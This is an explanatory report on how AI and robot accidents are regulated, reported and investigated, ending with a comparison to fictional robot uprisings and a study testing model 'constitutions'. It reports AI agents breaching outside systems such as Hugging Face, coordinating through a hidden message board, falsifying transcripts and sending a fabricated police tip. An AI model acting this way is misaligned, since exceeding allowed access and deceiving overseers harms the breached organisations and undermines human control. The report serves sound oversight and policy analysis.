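The state also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of that size. A court could also count misleading statements separately and reach a much larger sum. The order to change OpenAI's practices would matter more for prevention, because a judge could enforce it before another accident.

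Legislators have also considered rewarding careful developers with protection from lawsuits. An early version of SB 813 gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Immunity would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but it would also have given them less reason to fix dangers the certifier had missed. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in court but does not settle the case. Courts already treat compliance with robot standards similarly.

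### Who has to prove that a system is safe?

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its maker must show the aviation authority that the design meets every applicable requirement, including the limit on catastrophic failures. A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor in the United States needs federal permission to build it and to operate it. The company submits a safety analysis and pays for the hours government reviewers spend on it. Neither the aircraft nor the reactor can operate if the evidence is inconclusive.

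In the EU and the United States, the developer of a frontier model can usually proceed when evidence about the model's safety is inconclusive, because the authority has to find a breach before it can act. American car makers have a similar freedom. They certify their own vehicles, and the government later tests some of them and can order recalls. However, car makers certify against detailed federal standards, while AI developers mostly write their own.

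Whether a company or a regulator makes the decision matters most when nobody is sure what a model can do. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, it decided for itself which work could continue. Under a licensing system like aviation's, a regulator could have withheld approval because of that doubt alone.

### Should frontier models need prior approval?

Supporters of prior approval can point out that some harms are irreversible. A recall can't retrieve stolen data or copied weights, and a fine would come too late for the victims of a biological weapon. Approval would also require the developer to produce the evidence, and the developer has the models, the test results and the staff. It could help cautious developers too, by holding all developers in the same market to the same rule. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise to pause alone because less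 careful rivals would carry on.

The limited science of testing is a serious obstacle to licensing AI models. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test how safely agents act, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. A tester who checks only that the agent booked the right flight may overlook a serious mistake it made along the way. Aviation authorities can demand a failure rate because engineers know how to estimate one. Without a comparable method, an AI licensing office would have to refuse almost everything or approve models on evidence it could not properly judge.

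Qualified testers are also scarce. A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 delayed mandatory audits until 2030 so that the young auditing industry could grow, according to a State Assembly committee's analysis. The final law left out the audit requirement. An office without enough experts would probably depend on the developers' own staff, as the FAA depended on Boeing's before the 737 MAX crashes.

Opponents also worry about competition. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, has warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment and hold back innovation. A national licence would delay domestic developers while foreign ones continued, although a country with a large market could require the same licence from anyone selling there.

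Licensing could also concentrate the industry. If approval cost $50 million, a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.1% of it on approval, while one with $500 million would spend 10%. According to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*, critics of SB 1047 feared that it would crush developers who share their models openly. Legislators can exempt small companies, but a small company can still build a dangerous model, especially as computing becomes cheaper. A licensing office would also hold great power over a few companies, which a government could use to punish a developer it disliked.

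The objection about testing is strong against a licence that certifies a model's general safety, but much weaker against a licence to run a dangerous test or training run. An inspector can check whether a sandbox can reach the internet and whether the stop mechanism works without having to predict what the agents will do. Such checks could have found the network connections behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents, and the problem with the automatic stop that failed in September.

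## How are accidents and near misses reported and investigated?

An inspector who checks a test environment for AI agents needs to know how earlier environments failed, and learns this mostly from incident reports. Companies must report many accidents involving robots, automated cars and AI models, but they rarely have to report near misses. Neither California nor the EU requires an independent investigation when an AI model causes an incident.

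### Who must report what

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Published? | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA, for US workplaces | A work-related death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | 8 hours for a death, 24 hours for the rest | OSHA | Yes, as a data set | No |
| NHTSA's order on automated vehicles, as amended in June 2025 | A serious crash, such as one with a death, a hospital trip or an airbag deployment; lesser crashes with over $1,000 of damage | 5 days; monthly for lesser crashes | NHTSA, the US road safety agency | Yes, though companies can withhold some details | No |
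| EU AI Act, with deadlines from its Code of Practice | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | European Commission and, where appropriate, national authorities | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", which usually means death, injury or catastrophe | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | No, but legislators get a yearly summary from 2027 | Only some cases of deception by a model |

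NHTSA's order covers a crash if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't avoid reporting by handing control back to a person just before impact. Employers don't have to report near misses to OSHA, such as a robot arm narrowly missing a worker's head, even when the same movement could kill someone the next time.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, counted from when they discover it, which can be long after it happened. On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model in testing sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, nobody at the company noticed for 72 days. If the tip had counted as a critical safety incident, a report on day 87 would have been on time. From January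 2027, New York's law will allow 72 hours, and California's experts have proposed 48 hours, but a shorter deadline doesn't make developers detect incidents sooner.

### How aviation learns from failure

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach clearance near Washington and descended too early, but missed the high ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

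The FAA set up a scheme for reporting near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the scheme in 1976 and still runs it. A pilot who reports a mistake within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, provided the mistake was unintentional and was neither a crime nor an accident. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and removes names before sharing what it learns.

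The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975, so its investigators are independent of the agencies whose decisions they may have to judge. An investigator inside the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for instance, would have had to judge the FAA's own decisions about the 737 MAX. The NTSB cannot issue fines or write rules. Manufacturers and airlines supply experts to its investigations, but the board writes the analysis. Federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, though the factual evidence its staff collect can be used in court.

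National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports usually end with recommendations to named organisations. The Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days to those addressed to it, and can refuse them only on the record. The NTSB publicly grades each response and keeps the recommendation open until it is satisfied or stops pursuing it.

### The Tempe investigation

The NTSB used the same methods after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing. The operator in the driver's seat was looking at her phone.

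The board's 2019 report found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour and was about 110 metres from her, and hard braking could have stopped it in about 30 metres. But the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions at each change, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but a feature meant to prevent false alarms delayed any response by a second. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

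The NTSB named the distraction of Uber's test-car operator as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, both of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. The company had removed the second employee from each car, seldom checked whether the remaining one was watching the road, and had no safety manager for the test programme. A criminal court looked at much less of this. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

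The NTSB can explain an accident very well without getting the rules changed. For example, it recommended that NHTSA require safety assessments from companies before they test automated cars on public roads, but NHTSA still hadn't done so in June 2021, when it ordered companies to report crashes.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the robotaxi pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

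Cruise's written report to NHTSA the next day described the impact but not the dragging. In meetings with regulators, staff tried to play a video of the whole event but did not mention the dragging aloud. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing that part. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that over 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

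California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly for misrepresentation. The company later paid $112,500 to the state's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The total, about $2.1 million, was small for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permits cost Cruise far more, because it had to stop its driverless service.

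NHTSA could check Cruise's account because the accident happened on a public street and there was a video and an injured witness. A regulator has much less evidence to check when an AI agent acts inside a developer's own computers and the developer holds all the records.

### The federal guidance of October 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form did not load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes what followed. The White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. On 16 October NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on incidents during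 training and evaluation.

Under the guidance, an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The visa applications fit the definition of a control incident although nobody hacked anything, and the Hugging Face attack was both kinds of incident.

A near miss, in the agencies' definition, is an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. An agent that found an open route to the internet and finished its task without using it would probably qualify. The guidance groups its ten practices into five stages:

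| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff | Severity scores, drills, a channel for reports from outsiders |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Checking and protecting the monitors | Logs that agents cannot reach |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Saving the model and its records, pausing similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Checks before restarting | Replaying the incident to test whether new controls would catch it |
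| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Sharing timelines and transcripts with the victims' security staff |

The technical controls limit what an agent can reach and let staff stop it quickly.

Several of the other practices address problems that arose in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* recommends that investigators have people verify key facts and use models from a different family to cross-check them. In its investigation, METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The article also recommends that developers keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed, which is relevant here because agents had falsified parts of some transcripts.

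The recovery stage includes advice that has no parallel in machinery safety. If an incident happens during training, the developer should avoid fixes that make similar behaviour harder to detect later. Penalising a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, for example, can have this effect.

Companies should first meet their legal reporting duties, then voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with CAISSI, the federal testing centre, and with the NSA. Like NASA, which collects safety reports in aviation, CAISSI cannot fine those who report to it. But NASA publishes its reports with names removed, while CAISSI has stopped publishing even its assessments of models. If the government kept near-miss reports private too, other developers would gain little from them.

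### The people on the receiving end

A TechRadar article by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga criticises the guidance for overlooking the organisations that agents break into. By the article's count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 incidents between July and October, and about half of them reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so none belonged to the guidance's main audience.

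Late notice of a breach can also mean that evidence is lost, because many companies delete security logs after 90 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after an agent breached a government Medicare portal. Under a 90-day policy, that would leave six days to save the earliest logs. Google took roughly four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies, and by then the logs from those breaches would have been deleted under the same policy.

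Mitiga sells security services, so its co-founder has an interest in telling companies to monitor more. The claim that the guidance overlooks outsiders is also too strong, because under practice 8, developers should notify them, even if their systems were used only to reach another target. But the guidance doesn't explain how an affected company should run its own investigation. Under the guidance, developers revoke the stolen credentials they control, and the victim has to find and cancel the rest. The article's remedies, which include longer log retention and contracts that require AI suppliers to give notice, are mostly sensible and cheap compared with a breach.

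NIST may fill part of the gap. It plans to update its general guide to incident response and may add material on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

Mission Local reported that at a state hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Under the law, loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody was hurt in the breach. Catastrophic harm also counts, and the threshold for property loss is $1 billion. Stolen data can count as lost property because the law includes intangible property, but no one has claimed losses near that amount.

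The clause on models that deceive their developers is less clear. It excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", but ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception, so the exclusion may not apply. The agents used a hidden message board and falsified some records. The state could argue that this behavior undermined OpenAI's controls, but it would also have to show that the behavior materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. California's law bases its threshold on the size of the harm, so an agent that escapes and steals passwords may fall below it unless the escape also causes an injury, such as a broken arm.

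OpenAI now wants California law to cover training and evaluation. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed monitoring for conduct that could bypass an outside party's security controls and compromise confidential information. This monitoring would cover the Hugging Face attack but probably not the visa applications or the false police tip, because the models seem to have used forms that anyone could fill in.

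### GovAI's seven recommendations

The think tank GovAI published a policy brief by Zaheed Kara in September 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by developers, victims and government evaluators, although reporting laws already existed. It recommends that policymakers:

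1. make developers report near misses;
2. include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. pilot safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that report early and candidly;
7. make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry.

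Independent investigation would make the biggest difference. OpenAI told EU authorities about the attack, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood agreed not to assess how well the company had handled the warnings. When the NTSB investigated the Tempe crash, it did not need Uber's permission to examine the company's safety culture.

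Hugging Face announced the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible, so better tracing would have shortened the search for the attacker. But tracing might fail against an agent that hid its origin, and victims would therefore still need their own logs.

Near misses are difficult to handle because there can be so many of them. If a developer's agents carried out a million tasks a day and one in 100,000 produced a reportable near miss, there would be 3,650 reports a year. Two officials could read them all at an hour each. A looser definition that caught one task in 1,000 would require about 200 officials. GovAI's proposal therefore needs a severity threshold, and the federal guidance leaves companies to set their own severity scores.

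### Can a company afford to be candid?

Hoefer argues that an incident report becomes more sensitive as it becomes more useful. An account of what failed, when engineers knew about it and which safeguards fell short would help other developers prevent a repeat, but it would also help a plaintiff prove negligence. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, California cites more than 80 cases that the company itself had reported to the attorney general.

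Lawyers can advise a company to put its investigation under legal privilege, which keeps communications with its lawyers out of court. The federal guidance does not mention privilege, but National Law Review suggests that companies plan for it. Privilege protects the company, but an investigation run to preserve it is likely to produce less that outsiders can read. The same article predicts that the voluntary practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, so ignoring them could also put a company at legal risk.

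A safe harbour could change the company's calculation. Say an incident would cost a developer $10 million in liability, and there is a 20% chance that someone else will discover it. Reporting costs $10 million for certain, while silence costs $2 million on average. If concealment carries an extra penalty of C million dollars, reporting is the cheaper choice only when:

0.2 × (10 + C) > 10, so C > 40

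If a safe harbour halves the liability of companies that report, the penalty for hiding an incident needs to exceed only $15 million, because 0.2 × (10 + 15) = 5. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is too low with or without the safe harbour. These figures leave out damage to reputation and lost permits, which hurt Cruise more than its fines did, but they suggest that a safe harbour works best alongside a heavy penalty for hiding an incident.

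The main argument against a safe harbour is that it could leave victims without compensation and weaken the incentive to prevent accidents. A developer might also report everything to gain immunity. Aviation limits these risks by protecting pilots from penalties for minor mistakes, but not for accidents or crimes. It also keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of damages claims, while allowing the underlying facts to be used. A similar rule for AI could stop plaintiffs from using the report itself but still let Hugging Face sue using its own logs. In many cases, though, the developer would hold the only records, and a court would have to decide which of them the rule protected.

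IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also proposed safe harbours, along with a refundable deposit as an incentive to report. Developers would pay the deposit when they joined a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. The deposit would encourage reporting without taking away a victim's legal claim, but whoever judged good faith would have to do so without knowing what a company had left out.

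Employees can report too. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who disclose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must give these staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting. An engineer who noticed agents leaving notes for one another might not have been sure this qualified. NASA's scheme has no such threshold, so a pilot can report a confusing chart.

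### What incident databases count

Researchers have built public databases to make up for the missing official records. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, lets anyone submit a news article or other public account of harm or near harm involving AI. Editors check each submission and group accounts of the same event under one number. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a largely automated monitor. It scans news from around the world for articles about AI incidents or hazards and groups those that seem to describe the same event.

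Human editors compile some incident databases, and software compiles others. Editors can notice when two articles describe the same accident, but they can process only a limited number of articles. Software covers far more articles and languages, but is more likely to count one event as several or merge separate events. Both types of database help designers learn what kinds of failure have already happened. Neither can include incidents that never became public, and CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that such databases rely mainly on news and other public reports.

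Their totals therefore depend on how many incidents journalists cover. If 1,000 incidents happen every year and newspapers cover 10% of them, a database gains 100 entries. If coverage rises to 20% after a famous hack, it gains 200, although nothing has become more dangerous. Even a complete total, like the counts of robot deaths, would need a denominator to give an accident rate.

AI incidents are also hard to count because definitions differ. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting schemes in other industries, found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025 and adopted one that includes near misses. For the agent incidents of 2026, the Mitiga co-founder counts about 30 disclosed by developers and more than 80 in his own tally, while METR collected 44 cases. The Hugging Face attack could be one incident or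 700, depending on whether one counts attacks or agents.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed in October 2026 that interested countries start a small pilot for reporting AI incidents in common categories. He cited aviation as the model and wanted to include near misses that governments and businesses encounter when they use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Common categories would make counts comparable, but calculating a rate also requires the number of tasks that agents carried out, which only the developers and their customers have.

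Knowing the number of trials is not enough to estimate a failure rate in ordinary use if the trials were unusual. The UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of its 122 test runs in July, or about 8%. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns that this is not a failure rate for commercial products, because the testers had allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards.

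## How do robot uprisings in fiction compare with real accidents and safeguards?

Accident investigators ask what caused a disaster, what warnings people had and who was responsible. Readers can compare fictional robot uprisings with real accidents by asking the same questions about both.

### Five invented disasters

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. A company makes artificial workers from organic material and sells them by the million, and governments use them as soldiers. One of the company's scientists then alters a few hundred to make them more like people. The robots come to resent their masters, revolt, and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

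In Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942), a robot fails at its task without rebelling. Two men on Mercury send the robot, Speedy, to fetch selenium, which they need to repair their protection against the sun's heat. The selenium lies close to something that could destroy Speedy. The order was casual, so it has little force, and Speedy's makers have given this expensive model an unusually strong drive to protect itself. Speedy circles the selenium pool at the distance where this drive balances the order.

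Suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength of 4, and the danger pushes it away with a strength of 400/r², where r is the distance from the pool in metres. The two balance at 10 metres. Doubling the strength of the order would still leave the robot about 7 metres from the pool. In the story, one of the men walks into danger himself, because the robot's duty to save a person outranks both following the order and avoiding danger.

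In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship and the life support of three hibernating astronauts. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, HAL breaks down because it has to give the crew accurate information, but its superiors have told it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two men who are awake. HAL reports a fault that doesn't exist, and the men discuss disconnecting it. It kills one of them and the three sleepers before the survivor disconnects it by hand.

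In *The Terminator* (1984), the US military hands control of its defences to a computer network called Skynet, which decides that all humans are a threat and starts a nuclear war. The first sequel adds that Skynet's operators had tried to switch it off.

The film *I, Robot* (2004) takes little from Asimov's book of the same name except some characters and his laws for robots. In the film, a manufacturer sells household robots that stay connected to its central computer, VIKI, for updates. VIKI concludes that because people endanger themselves with wars and pollution, its duty to protect them requires it to take control. It uses the connection to make the robots confine people to their homes.

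| | *R.U.R.* | "Runaround" | *2001* | *The Terminator* | *I, Robot* | Recorded accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A scientist's change to a few hundred robots | A weak order and a strong drive for self-protection | Conflicting orders | Military control given to one system | A computer's reading of its own safety rules | Design errors, shared faults, missing or bypassed safeguards |
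| Motive | Resentment | None | Finishing the mission, avoiding disconnection | Survival | Protecting humanity | None; for AI agents, mostly a high score |
| Machines | Millions | One | One | One network, later an army | One computer and a fleet | Usually one, sometimes a fleet or hundreds of agents |
| Speed | Years of build-up, then a sudden revolt | Hours | Days | A fraction of a second to decide | One night | Seconds at a machine, days or months for AI agents |
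| Warning signs | Robots' unexplained fits; a massacre by robot soldiers | The robot doesn't return | A false fault report | Almost none | The inventor's death and the clues he left | Often earlier failures that people dismissed |
| Safeguards shown | An electric fence | Built-in laws | A twin computer on Earth, a manual airlock, disconnection | An attempt to switch it off, in the sequel | Built-in laws; a substance that can destroy VIKI | Fences, automatic stops, monitors, staged updates |
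| Held responsible | The managers, who die too | Nobody | Nobody on screen | An engineer, in the sequel | VIKI | Makers, employers and operators, though not always |

### Where the stories mislead

Of these five disasters, only the one in *R.U.R.* clearly depends on resentment or hatred. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a larger sample. A language model labelled the reasons for machines' bad decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 works. The most common were misinterpreted instructions (14.8%), sacrificing some people for a greater total benefit (14.6%) and conflicting goals (11.9%). Self-preservation accounted for 5.1%. The percentages are rough because the model relied on its memory of the works, but they suggest that malicious robots are more typical of science fiction's popular image than of its plots.

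Fiction's more persistent mistake is to give the danger a humanlike body. The faulty CrowdStrike update and the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face had wider effects than any robot on record, and neither involved a physical body. One of the best understood hazards of real humanoid robots is that they fall over.

Skynet also becomes dangerous in a single moment, whereas the Hugging Face attack followed two months of smaller signs, such as an agent's note about a missing file. Someone waiting for the system to "wake up" would have had no reason to act on those signs.

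The largest omission is the people who work on safety. None of the five works shows an integrator assessing the finished installation or an inspector examining it. In *I, Robot*, one company designs the robots, updates them and runs the computer that controls them. Writers have a good reason to leave safety engineers out, because effective safeguards would prevent the disaster the plot needs. But an audience that knows only these stories could easily conclude that only a hero can stop a faulty machine from causing a catastrophe.

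### Where they come close

HAL's predicament resembles a common design problem, in which people give a system two requirements without deciding which should take priority when they conflict, so the choice is left to the system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faced a similar conflict between the rules of their tasks and the persistence that their training had rewarded. Neither HAL nor the agents needed ill will to harm people.

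Asimov's literal-minded robots have a real counterpart in the robot that crushed a man at the Michigan die-casting plant in 1984. It kept pushing because it had not completed its programmed movement. Its program took no account of the man's life, just as Speedy's circling took no account of the lives of the two men.

*I, Robot* illustrates common-cause failure well. The new robots all obey VIKI because they have the same connection. The manufacturer's older robots lack it, which an engineer would call diversity, and they try to protect people from the new ones. *R.U.R.* also includes a common cause. The managers barricade themselves behind an electrified fence, which protects them only until the robots seize the power station that supplies it.

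### The Three Laws of Robotics

Barthelmess and Furbach (2014), in *Do we need Asimov's Laws?*, explain that Asimov wanted to get away from the "Frankenstein" pattern, in which an artificial being turns on its maker. He gave his robots built-in rules, and first listed all three in "Runaround":

1. A robot may not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey people's orders unless they conflict with the First Law.
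3. A robot must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the other laws.

Asimov had ruled out revolt, so he built his plots around problems with the robots' rules. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), robots keep rushing to save workers from radiation that is harmless to people in short doses but destroys robots. The managers order a few robots built without the duty to prevent harm. A character then points out that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to catch it.

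A detective in *The Naked Sun* (1957) notices that a robot can obey the First Law only as far as it understands what it is doing. A murderer could have one robot prepare a poison and another serve it, with neither aware of the result. In a later novel, robots on the planet Solaria harm outsiders freely because their makers taught them that only people with a Solarian accent are human.

Asimov's method of plotting his robot stories is more useful to an engineer than his laws of robotics. He takes a rule that sounds safe and looks for a situation in which following it does damage, much as an engineer does in a hazard analysis.

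### Why engineers do not build to the Three Laws

Engineers need testable requirements, but Asimov's First Law does not define harm. Harm could include a bruise, an insult or the loss of a job, and a literal reading of the law would forbid a surgical robot from making a cut. Collaborative robots, by contrast, have force limits that an integrator can measure.

The First Law also sets no acceptable level of risk. Even with a reliable stop, the arm in the lathe shop could never move without some chance of injuring the worker. Standing still could break the law too, because it forbids harm through inaction and the worker might hurt his back lifting the blanks himself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued similarly in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a robot required to minimise the probability of harm would never act on the Second Law, because there is always some way to make harm to somebody slightly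 less likely.

To obey the laws, a robot would also have to recognise every person, understand the situation and predict the results of both acting and waiting, which robots cannot reliably do. Some of the models that Sun and colleagues tested could not even recognise a doll. A laser scanner avoids most of this difficulty because it doesn't need to distinguish people from other objects.

Asimov's laws make the robot responsible for safety, whereas real law treats a robot as a product and places the duties on people and companies. After Uber's test car crashed in Tempe, for example, investigators criticised poor supervision, which no rule in the car's software could have corrected.

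Barthelmess and Furbach conclude that robots do not need Asimov's laws. They point out that cars protect people by braking automatically for obstacles, without being programmed with those laws. They would instead ban people from building or using robots that violate the First Law, through a treaty similar to the one banning chemical weapons. They admit that the ban would be hard to enforce because anyone can arm a harmless drone. They also argue that robots pose no real menace and that the fear of them comes from religion and history. That claim was too strong even in 2014, because factory workers had been dying in robot accidents for 35 years.

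### Laws addressed to people

Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and David Woods of Ohio State University proposed three alternative laws in 2009:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it, taken as one system, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people in a way that suits their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and in keeping with the first two laws.

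The first law puts the duty on whoever deploys the robot. Murphy and Woods wanted developers to write safety plans, fit recorders like those in aircraft, and design for predictable trouble such as a lost radio signal. Under the second law, a hospital robot could take orders from a nurse and ignore a hacker. The third law covers the handover of control from a machine back to a person, which went badly wrong on both fatal 737 MAX flights.

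In Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), Woods called the usual cultural view of robots "anti-people, pro-robot" because it assumes that people make mistakes and robots will do better. His complaint applies to Asimov as much as to advertisements for automation, since both rely on the machine to supply good judgement.

IEEE Computer Society's *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016) objects that both Asimov's laws and the alternative ones assume that a robot can make moral decisions. The objection applies better to the second alternative law, which asks a robot to judge what a person's role entitles them to, than to the first, which binds people. An integrator would complain instead that "the highest standards" gives no number, so somebody still has to work out whether a stop function needs performance level c or d.

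### Testing a model on science fiction

Written rules for robots have returned as "constitutions", lists of principles that developers now give language models to follow. Sermanet and colleagues used science fiction to write and test such lists.

Researchers asked a language model to name works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. It listed 824 films, television series, novels and scientific books. For each one, the model identified the key moments, described the situation in general terms, gave the robot or AI's decision and generated better and worse alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers, from which the model also derived more than 13,000 rules.

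Three human raters checked only a small part of this, labelling 264 answers to 51 questions as desirable or undesirable. The questions came from six works, including *R.U.R.*, "Runaround", *2001* and *The Terminator*. The main results cover the 189 answers on which all three raters agreed. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then judged the same answers, first normally and then under an "adversary" instruction to swap its ideas of good and bad.

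| Whose judgement | Agreement with the raters | Agreement under the adversary instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The machines in the stories | 21.2% | Not applicable |
| Random choice | 52.4% | 51.3% |
| Gemini without written rules | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemini with Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Gemini with the Three Laws, amended once by a model | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Gemini with 128 rules from science fiction, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

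The paper's summary reports results of 95.8% and 92.3% with constitutions, but the two figures come from different sets of rules. The amended Three Laws did best in normal use but fell below chance under the adversary instruction. The rules that did best under that instruction run to more than 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel, so no robot operator could easily review them.

Sermanet and colleagues suggest that specific rules resist tampering better because they need less moral interpretation. Their example is a rule against leaving a fenced area, which a model can apply even if it has good and bad reversed. Machine builders have relied on the same principle for decades, but they also install a physical fence.

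Several features of the test make the models look better than they might be in use. Without written rules, Gemini was asked to judge whether an answer was desirable, but with rules it only had to judge whether the answer broke them, which is easier. The difference between the original Three Laws and the amended version was nine answers out of 189. The model had also already learned the stories in training, and it recalled some of them wrongly. For example, it described Skynet as trying to save the planet, but the film's Skynet sees people as a threat to itself.

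The fictional machines' low score is not surprising, since writers choose moments of conflict and the raters judged only a handful of works. A greater weakness is that Gemini judged actions without carrying them out. Sun and colleagues later found that models that refused dangerous requests in text often complied when they controlled a robot's arms.

Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the whole world into paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible. Sermanet and colleagues also argue that a broadly capable AI would have the common sense to know that nobody wanted this. Gemini's answers support the claim that models understand what people mean, but do not establish that models will act on that understanding. OpenAI's agents, for example, often acknowledged that Hugging Face was out of bounds and attacked it anyway.

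### Do the stories shape fear and policy?

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge examined 300 fictional and non-fictional works for their 2019 paper, *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They found four recurring hopes, each with a matching fear. For instance, people hope that AI will give them power over others, and fear that it will use that power against them. This helps explain why a story can both make a technology appealing and warn against it.

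The same year, Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan published a survey of more than 1,000 people in the UK, who rated eight such visions of AI. Only two, an easier life and a longer life, produced more excitement than concern. The survey did not establish that fiction caused the concern. People who already worry about AI may choose to watch films about it, and the concern may also come from newspaper reports of real job losses and accidents.

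In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published *Portrayals and Perceptions of AI and Why They Matter*, based on workshops with Cave, Dihal and others. The report warned that exaggerated hopes and fears, along with too many portrayals of humanlike robots, could misinform public debate and affect research funding and regulation. It recommended a wider range of stories and more public discussion. Like the survey, it is better evidence of what people imagine than of how much films have changed any particular law.

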